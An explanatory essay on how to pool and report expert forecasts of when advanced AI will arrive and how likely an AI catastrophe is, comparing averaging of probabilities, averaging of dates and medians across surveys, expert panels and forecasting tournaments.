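A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is a curve showing the probability that it arrives by each date. Analysts can average several experts' curves in two ways. The linear pool averages the probabilities the experts give for each date. Quantile averaging takes a probability, such as 10%, and averages the dates at which the experts' curves reach it. On a chart with dates along the bottom, the first method averages vertically and the second horizontally. If only one expert thinks an early date is plausible, the linear pool keeps a share of that expert's probability, but quantile averaging can remove almost all of it.

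### Two experts, thirty years apart

Suppose one expert's forecast is a normal distribution centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of 2 years, and another's is centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of 5 years. The first expert gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2030. The second gives a chance of about one in a billion, because 2030 is six standard deviations earlier than 2060. The average of the two probabilities is 25%.

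To average the dates instead, let z be the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a chosen probability, such as −1.28 for 10% or 0 for 50%. The averaged date is

((2030 + 2z) + (2060 + 5z)) / 2 = 2045 + 3.5z,

which describes a new normal distribution centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 3.5 years. The year 2030 is about 4.3 standard deviations before its centre, so the chance of arrival before 2030 is about 0.001%.

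| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival before 2030 | 25% | 0.001% |
| Year the chance reaches 10% | 2028 | 2040 |
| Year the chance reaches 50% | 2038 | 2045 |
| Year the chance reaches 90% | 2064 | 2049 |
| Chance of arrival from 2040 to 2050 | 1% | 85% |

Quantile averaging puts 85% of the probability in a decade that the first expert considers almost impossible and the second considers about 2% likely. That could be sensible if both experts understand the process but one places it too early and the other too late, so their errors cancel. If one expert is right about how AI progresses and the other is wrong, the linear pool is the better summary, as it is for single probabilities.

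Averaging the dates also makes the forecast look far more certain, with a standard deviation of 3.5 years, compared with 15.5 for the linear pool. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, credit Lichtendahl and colleagues with showing in 2013 that horizontal averaging gives the more concentrated forecast. This helps if the experts' own ranges are too wide, but if they are too narrow, vertical averaging works better because it widens the result.

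Yu and colleagues found that vertical and horizontal averaging can each work better in different parts of the curve. Their method, radial averaging, uses lines that fan out from one or more chosen points, so the direction changes gradually from vertical to horizontal or back. An analyst of AI timelines could average vertically at early dates, so that the pooled forecast still reflects a worried minority, and horizontally at late ones. But they tested the method on forecasts of Covid deaths, which could soon be checked against outcomes. Without outcomes to check AI timelines against, choosing vertical averaging for early dates amounts to deciding in advance that the minority should count.

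### Dates that run to half a million years

In real surveys, a few extremely late answers can also dominate an average of dates, as happened in the survey from the early 2010s. The 2023 survey of AI researchers asked half of its respondents in how many years they would give advanced AI a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of existing. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw answers. For high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, the median answer for a 10% chance was 5 years and the mean was 41 years. For the automation of all occupations, the median was 40 years and the mean was about 508,000 years.

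Someone who gives a 95% chance that advanced AI will never arrive has no date by which they consider its arrival 10% likely, so an analyst who averages experts' 10% dates cannot include them.

Medians avoid both problems, although they can ignore a large minority of early dates, just as they can ignore a minority of high probabilities. They also make the direction of averaging almost irrelevant. The date by which half the respondents have reached 10% is both the median of their 10% dates and the date at which their median probability reaches 10%. (With an even number of respondents, the analyst has to average the middle two, so the direction still matters for the two experts above.)

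### How the surveys pooled their answers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* pooled its survey responses in the simplest way, by reporting the median date respondents gave for each probability. The median preserves an early date when most respondents share it, as in one group whose median date for a 10% chance was 2023. It doesn't show how much earlier the earliest individual answers were.

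Grace and colleagues used the linear pool for the 2023 survey. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves' probabilities at every date. The pooled forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For the automation of all occupations, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116.

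A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it can match any two of a person's three answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, the curve was far off at the 10% or the 90% answer, never at the 50% one. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In another case, the odds at the 10% answer were wrong by a factor of 13, which would turn 10% into either 59% or 0.8%.

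The fitted gamma curves misrepresented some individuals' tails badly because the measure of error treated a gap of five percentage points as equally serious near 50% and near 99%. Replacing them with curves that passed through all three of each individual's answers barely changed the pooled forecast, so the poor fits did not noticeably hide the group's tail.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, also fitted gamma curves, using answers from 289 researchers to a survey begun in 2019. They had planned to use the linear pool, which averages probabilities, but instead took the median of each of the curves' two parameters, shape and scale, because they had evidence that this method forecast more accurately and was less sensitive to outliers. The pooled curve gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The linear pool gave almost the same year,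 but the new curve was steeper, so it gave less probability to much earlier and much later dates.

Taking the two medians separately can produce a curve that most of the panel would reject. The average waiting time under a gamma curve is its shape multiplied by its scale. Suppose three experts' curves are:

| | Shape | Scale | Average wait | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 years | 59% |
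| Expert 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 years | 54% |
| Expert 3 | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 0.005% |
| Median parameters | 10 | 10 | 100 years | 0.005% |
| Linear pool | – | – | 47 years | 38% |

Two of the three experts think arrival within 20 years is more likely than not, yet the median parameters give exactly the third expert's curve. The real survey shows no sign of such an extreme result, since its 50% date hardly depended on the method. But the example shows that a method with "median" in its name doesn't always give a result near the middle of the experts' views.

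Zhang and colleagues also advise caution with the curve's distant dates. A gamma distribution assumes that the event will eventually happen, though some respondents may think it never will. This assumption probably makes the curve too steep.

### What changes when an analyst picks the median

Adamczewski used the same fitted curves to compare the mean and the median of the probabilities at each date. The median reached low probabilities later than the mean did for every milestone shown, from truck driving to the automation of all tasks, because a minority of high answers pulls the mean up at early dates. At later dates the median gave the higher probability, because most respondents consider the milestone nearly certain to have happened by then and a minority of low answers pulls the mean down.

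The raw answers from respondents who had to give a probability for a fixed date show the same pattern:

| Event | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do every task better | 10 years | 10% | 18.3% |
| | 20 years | 30% | 34.7% |
| | 40 years | 50% | 54.6% |
| Machines can do every occupation better | 10 years | 0% | 6.0% |
| | 20 years | 2% | 12.3% |
| | 50 years | 10% | 24.7% |

For occupations, some researchers thought automation within ten years was possible, which is visible in the mean but not in the medians. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found that the fitted curves formed two clusters, one with probabilities near zero and the other near 100%, so no single pooled curve describes the group well.

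Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, but it would not work without winsorizing (limiting extreme values) because too many of the curves gave values close to 0% or 100%. The ordinary mean roughly matched a geometric mean in which probabilities below 10% counted as 10% and those above 90% counted as 90%. Adamczewski thinks these limits are severe, since the survey asked for 10% and 90% dates.

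Adamczewski chose the median, mostly for convenience, with "very low" confidence that it was an improvement, but was more confident in recommending that charts show the range of opinion. Earlier charts had a narrow 95% band around the pooled curve. The band showed how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers could mistake it for agreement among researchers. Adamczewski replaced it with a band showing the middle half of individual forecasts. On a combined question about tasks and occupations, the median forecast reached 20% in 2048, while the middle half of forecasts for that year ranged from 1% to 60%.

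The wording of the question can matter as much as the pooling rule. In the survey, respondents who were asked for the year by which every task would have a 50% chance of automation gave a median answer of 20 years away. Others were asked for the probability of automation within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Grace and colleagues gave the two formats equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

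Public discussion may exaggerate the early dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the result for tasks, whose 50% date is 69 years earlier than the one for occupations.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and asks the same people for forecasts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys, which included 339 experts, among them computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

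People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. The institute weights the answers to correct for such differences, and says the weighting doesn't substantially change the results.

For an uncertain quantity, panelists typically give the values that they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The headline figure is usually the median of their 50% values. These answers give more information than a single best guess, but they don't show how a panelist spreads the first 25% of probability over time. A panelist whose 25% date is 2039 might put the 5% date at 2028 or at 2036, and any probability reported for the years before 2039 comes from the curve that an analyst fits.

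The institute also averages the experts' whole distributions, which is the linear pool. In the first surveys, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues then divide the variance of such distributions into each expert's own uncertainty and disagreement between experts. Over all the questions that allowed this calculation, uncertainty within experts accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%.

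The split between variance within experts' forecasts and variance between them indicates when a median is likely to leave out early dates. If each expert is very uncertain but they all agree, the early dates appear in everyone's forecast and the median 10% date will include them. If each is confident but they disagree, only a pooled distribution or a chart of individual answers will show the early dates. The two experts with forecasts around 2030 and 2060 are an example of the second case. The variance within their forecasts averages (4 + 25) / 2 = 14.5 and the variance between them is 15² = 225, so disagreement accounts for 94% of the total. The real panel falls between the two cases.

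The panel forecast the arrival of AGI in its eighth survey, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

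Readers can easily overlook that the 25% is conditional. Multiplying it by the 80% chance that the condition is met suggests a chance of about 20% by 2039, although the product of two medians may differ from the median of the experts' own products.

The same survey asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would take. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the expected increase had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

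### Three scenarios and a missing slow one

One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked which would best match reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. No option describes stagnation. The essay argues that this set of scenarios could anchor respondents and lead them to expect faster progress.

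One of the panel's researchers replied that "best matching" places anything slower under the slow scenario and anything faster under the rapid one. Some respondents had complained that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. The researcher added that the question was not meant to measure extreme possibilities and that other questions covered a wider range.

This reply answers the complaint that respondents had no valid choice, but not the complaint about anchoring, which only an experiment with a different set of scenarios could settle. At least the software part of the slow scenario looks less ambitious after METR's result in May 2026. The question also loses detail at the fast end, because someone who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2027 has to choose the same category as someone who expects somewhat less capable AI in 2030.

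A later addition to the essay raises a more serious problem. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. An expert should answer 23% whether they were certain that 23% of panelists would choose it or thought this only slightly more likely than not.

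The difference between the expected share and the most likely share matters most for unlikely events. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of progress so fast that every panelist would call it rapid, and a 90% chance of progress that no panelist would call rapid. The expected share of panelists calling it rapid is 10%, but the most likely share is zero. An expert who answered with the most likely share would report no risk of rapid progress. The institute has since corrected its wording and now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panelists.

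### Older forecasts beside current ones

Kilian and colleagues' respondents rated advanced AI as more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years (66 out of 100) than within 20 years (42). These periods don't overlap, yet their scores add up to 108, another sign that the scores are not probabilities.

Surveys that asked for dates give a better record, although each defined advanced AI differently:

| Forecast | When made | Early date | Middle date |
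|---|---|---|---|
| *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, one group | Early 2010s | 10% by 2023 | 50% by 2048 |
| Earlier survey by Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 10% by 2029 | 50% by 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 10% by 2027 | 50% by 2047 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Spring 2026 | 25% by 2039 | 50% by 2050 |

These rows don't form a trend, because the participants, pooling rules and definitions all changed. The first group's 10% forecast for 2023 implied a 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence would not arrive by then, so its absence would not make the forecast a mistake.

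Early and middle dates can also move in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2023, the 50% date for automating all occupations moved earlier while the 10% date moved later. Someone who followed only the 50% date would have missed that researchers had come to see less chance of automation happening very soon.

The choice of panel can matter more than the pooling method. Half of the forecasters in the group that Epoch AI describes expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

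The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts even earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In the 2023 survey, the pooled chance of a roughly similar milestone by 2027 was 10%. So a date in the early tail of the older forecast is near the middle of the newer one. The newer forecast's dates are also earlier because it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

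Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's forecasts had changed little in August. The forecasts jumped in November mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model.

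The forecasters revised their views after apparently seeing something they had thought unlikely, but that doesn't prove their new dates right. METR's estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters also tried methods based on other evidence, such as self-reports of how much AI speeds up work, and their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But METR's report was the biggest influence on the group, so the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent forecasts would be.

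A large panel could include these six forecasters without changing its headline result. Suppose 94 other experts each gave a 3% chance of arrival before 2028 and a 10% date of 2035, while the six each gave 50% and a 10% date of 2027. The median probability would stay at 3%, and the average 10% date would be only about six months earlier. The linear pool would rise to 5.8%, and the six would contribute just over half of that.

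## Are the highest estimates information or noise?

In the panel of ten experts, one answer of 50% makes up more than half of the sum of all ten. Removing it lowers the mean from 9.4% to 4.9% and the median from 1.5% to 1%, so it matters a great deal why that expert wrote 50%. Two good reasons to distrust such answers are that people handle small probabilities badly and that worried people may be more willing to fill in surveys. But low estimates have faults too, and no forecasting record is long enough to show which experts are right about a rare catastrophe.

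### Careless answers and small probabilities

A careless high answer distorts a mean far more than a careless low one. Suppose 100 people all believe that a risk is 0.1%, but two of them answer 50%, either because they misread the question or to mean "I have no idea". The mean rises to 1.1%, eleven times what everyone believes. If the same two people had answered 0%, the mean would have fallen only to 0.098%.

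An error rate of 2% is quite plausible. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that 196 of the 2,778 participants gave lower probabilities for later dates. For example, a participant might give a milestone a 30% chance of happening within ten years but a 20% chance within twenty, which is impossible. The researchers could find and remove these answers because they had asked for several probabilities, but a single estimate of the chance of extinction can't be checked this way.

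People also favour round numbers, so someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 0.01% chance may write 0%, or 1%, which is a hundred times what they believe.

Wording can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' median estimate of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, from 5% to about one in 15 million, when the question used odds and gave examples of other unlikely events. The examples may have helped people express a belief that percentages had obscured, or they may have suggested very small numbers. Either way, answers that change this much with the wording contain little information about the risk, whether they are high or low.

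AI researchers may be less suggestible than the public. Grace and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that examples would drastically lower researchers' answers: researchers have quantitative training, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. But the survey did not test this, because its extinction questions differed only in the cause and the period. A study could test it by randomly assigning AI researchers to answer in percentages or in odds, with and without examples.

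### Who takes part

Even if every answer is careful, a survey can overstate the average estimate when worried people are more likely to respond. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers put a risk at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%, so the mean for the whole group is 4.8%. If 30% of the worried group and 10% of the rest answer a survey, the published mean will be 9%.

Saeri and colleagues concede that this may have affected their own panel. They invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 panelists came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Panelists also rated the severity of risks only in their own areas, and Saeri and colleagues think the panelists may have been especially concerned about those risks. A specialist in AI-enabled weapons may know more about the danger than other people, but may also have chosen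 the subject because it seemed frightening.

One result suggests that specialists do not inflate every risk they study. Saeri and colleagues also asked everyone on the panel to choose the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came 8th out of 24 in that vote, but only 20th in the severity ratings, which came from people with relevant expertise. The evidence is weak because the two questions measured different things.

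The 2023 survey had more safeguards against selection bias. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and participants received $50 or an equivalent reward. Grace and colleagues compared samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The industry gap probably matters little, since respondents from industry and academia gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people already deeply worried about AI did not dominate the survey. These checks make a large bias less likely, but they cannot show how the people who declined would have answered.

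Selection is harder to dismiss in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants who were strongly concerned about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

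That would be a reason to discount the highest long-run estimates. But someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the end of the century. And a sceptic's very low probability for 2100 is equally hard to check in the near term.

### Do informed people worry more?

High estimates would deserve more weight if they came from people who understood the subject better. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field looked for this pattern among 111 AI experts. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". They also rated their agreement with nine statements about AI.

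One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of respondents knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The more familiar people were with it, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others.

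Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, the median of a broad survey would partly reflect the views of people who have never encountered the main arguments, and the high estimates of a better-informed minority would deserve extra weight.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and dismissing the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in opinion. About one in ten of the people Field emailed responded, and only 87 reached the last third of the survey. People already interested in AI safety may have been more willing to take part. The survey also measured agreement with statements, so it does not show that informed people give higher probabilities.

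The roughly ten safety researchers could have produced most of the correlation. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they averaged 3.5 out of 4 for familiarity with instrumental convergence and everyone else averaged about 1, the difference between the groups would be enough to give a correlation of about −0.2, even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's opinion.

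The direction of causation is also unclear. Learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The survey's best test of these explanations was an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to establish an effect, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of how years of study might change someone's views.

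A sceptic could also use the survey to argue the opposite, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning concepts, such as Markov random fields. Whether that makes them less informed depends on which knowledge matters for predicting a catastrophe, and we cannot tell that from the survey.

The much larger 2023 survey found a similar but modest pattern. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues caution that people may think more about the subject because they are already concerned.

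One table in their paper shows a far wider gap, probably because it swaps one group's figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. It reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But another table gives the first group a median of 5% for the same outcomes, which would be impossible if 71% had answered above 10%. If the first group's figures were swapped, the correct comparison is 41% with 34%. The two groups together then average 38%, which matches the survey as a whole.

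### Careless low answers

People who have barely considered a question can write 0% as easily as 50%. A median limits the effect of these errors only if about as many answers are too low as too high. If nine experts would, after careful thought, answer 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 30%, their median would be 5%.

| What happens | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers carefully | 5% | 8.7% |
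| One expert writes 0% instead of 20%, another 50% instead of 0.1% | 5% | 12.0% |
| Two experts write 0% instead of 10% and 20% | 1% | 5.4% |

In the second case, one answer moves from above the median to below it, another moves the opposite way, and the median doesn't change. In the third, both answers move from above to below, and the median falls by four-fifths while the mean falls by less than two-fifths. Choosing the median because people make mistakes therefore requires an assumption about the direction of those mistakes. If most careless respondents dismiss the risk without thinking, the median will be too low, however large the survey is.

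### How the tournament's forecasters have done so far

A track record might show whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

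| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. This counts against treating the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk as the neutral view and the experts' higher ones as noise.

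However, this result is weaker evidence than it may appear. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four outcomes were independent, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. They also concern how capable AI has become, and someone can expect rapid progress without expecting it to kill people.

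On the climate questions, however, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, and they happened to be closer in the field that did change quickly.

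Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, which supports using the median for ordinary short-term questions.

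The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. An analyst who kept only the most accurate forecasters would therefore have no reason to expect a higher or lower estimate of AI risk.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if it happens, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91) if it doesn't.

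### Why short records cannot rank small probabilities

The same imbalance affects any test of rare-event forecasts. Over 100 independent trials, an event with a 1% chance per trial has a 37% chance of never occurring, and one with a 0.1% chance per trial has a 90% chance. So 100 trials without the event favour the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. It would take about 330 such trials to favour it by 20 to 1.

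There is no such series of trials for human extinction. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a single outcome is consistent with a wide range of underlying probabilities. Another year without extinction is slightly more likely if the sceptics are right, but most of the worried experts would also have predicted one.

Such differences barely affect the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. But over 100 questions about events that don't happen, always saying 0.1% instead of 1% improves a forecaster's total score by only 0.0099, the same as saying 51% instead of 50% on a single question that resolves "yes".

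A less accurate forecaster can also get a better score. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, and one person forecasts 1% for every event while another forecasts 0.1%. The second person is wrong by a factor of ten but will have the better Brier score if none of the events happens, which has a 37% chance. The "no change" formula did well in the tournament partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen.

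### Weighting experts by performance

Some elicitations give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which come from the same field and have answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The best-known method is the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Researchers have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. That problem shares some of AI's difficulties because nobody has observed an ice sheet collapse.

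*Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* gives an example of the questions: if the world warms by 5°C by 2100, how many millimetres will run-off from Greenland add to sea level? For each quantity, experts gave the values they thought it had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. They answered seed questions in the same way, and the researchers used those answers to choose a weighted combination of the experts.

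The classical model scores each expert on two qualities. Calibration measures whether the true answers fall where they should. Out of 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one answer below the 5% value, nine between the 5% and 50% values, nine between the 50% and 95% values, and one above the 95% value. If sᵢ is the share of answers that actually fell in each of these four ranges, pᵢ is the share that should have, and N is the number of questions, the model calculates

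2N × (s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)).

It then uses a chi-square distribution to convert the result into a calibration score, which is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

| | Below 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
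| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The second quality is information, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Expert B is overconfident, because half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Even if B had three times A's information score, B's weight would be less than a thousandth of A's.

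This is a principled way to discount experts because it depends on their past errors, not on how extreme their views are. An expert with an alarming forecast and a good record would keep a high weight. But the method works best for quantities, since measuring skill at estimating probabilities takes far more seed questions. Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence favoring performance weights over equal weights comes from estimates of quantities, not of event probabilities.

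The method is already hard to apply to ice sheets. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that it can be difficult to calibrate experts against known data when they are assessing something that nobody has observed and whose causes are poorly understood. The three values also do not describe the extremes, because an expert's 95% value does not show how bad the remaining 5% could be. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections about Antarctic ice sheet responses* fitted three types of curve to experts' answers and found that the choice of curve considerably affected the projected sea-level rise, particularly in the tails. Researchers have also disagreed about how to combine experts' answers. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) responded to another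 team's alternative method for their own earlier elicitation.

AI catastrophe is harder still. Organisers could use AI test scores or spending on computer chips as seed questions, but they would have to assume that people who predict these well are also better at judging the chance of extinction. The tournament's results do not support that assumption.

Hanea and colleagues tried weighting experts without seed questions, using other signs of skill such as the quality of their reasoning, willingness to change their minds and whether their estimates were more precise than multiples of ten. Most of their methods did better than a simple average or median. But one of their datasets concerned whether studies in the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, and nobody knows whether experts who show these signs are also good at judging rare catastrophes.

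Performance weights can have a large effect even when the performance is irrelevant. Suppose one member of the panel of ten received 70% of the weight for their answers to seed questions about AI test scores, and the other nine shared the rest equally. If the favoured expert was one of those who said 0.1%, the weighted average would be 3.2%. If it was the one who said 25%, the average would be 19.8%.

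## What should a survey publish, and how should a decision use it?

A survey should publish enough for readers to see how much the experts disagree and to recalculate the result with another pooling rule. For the panel of ten, the mean of 9.4% can justify a safeguard that the median of 1.5% cannot. If organisers publish only one of these figures, they decide for readers whether the safeguard is justified, perhaps without noticing.

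### What "the full distribution" can mean

Organisers who promise to publish "the full distribution" could mean any of these:

- each expert's own distribution, such as 70 points on "negligible" harm, 20 on "catastrophic" and the rest in between;
- the spread of answers across experts, such as ten estimates from 0.01% to 50%;
- a pooled curve, which averages the experts' distributions into one.

A pooled curve shows the combined probability of a catastrophe but not how many experts think one could happen. Suppose all ten members of one panel give a catastrophe a 10% chance, while in another panel one member gives 100% and the other nine give zero. The pooled curve shows 10% for both. The first panel agrees, so more discussion would probably change little. In the second panel someone is completely wrong, and the organisers should find out why the members disagree before anyone relies on the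 10%.

A list of single estimates shows how much experts disagree but not how unsure each one is. Collecting each expert's distribution adds that information and can also improve accuracy. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared several ways of predicting quantities that experts had estimated in 49 studies. Averaging the experts' distributions and taking the median of the result gave 29% less error than averaging the experts' medians. The published version, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2021), covers 530 experts and 580 questions. The researchers could check the answers to those questions, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI catastrophes.

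Sometimes organisers should not pool at all. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, points out that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests working out separately what each view would mean for the decision. For example, after the sceptics and worried experts debated AI risk for eight weeks, their medians were 0.12% and 20%. A policymaker would learn more from a curve for each group than from a single curve that averages them.

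### A minimum report

Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, reviewed 16 guidelines on expert elicitation and found few points common to all of them. One was that experts should give reasons for their judgments. Bojke and colleagues add that transparent reporting lets others check an elicitation and use its results in their own analysis.

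The table proposes a minimum report and fills it in for the panel of ten.

| Item | Panel of ten | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer, without names | 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% | To check the results and try other rules |
| Mean and median | 9.4% and 1.5% | To see whether a few high answers dominate |
| 10th and 90th percentiles | 0.055% and 37.5% | To see how widely opinion varies |
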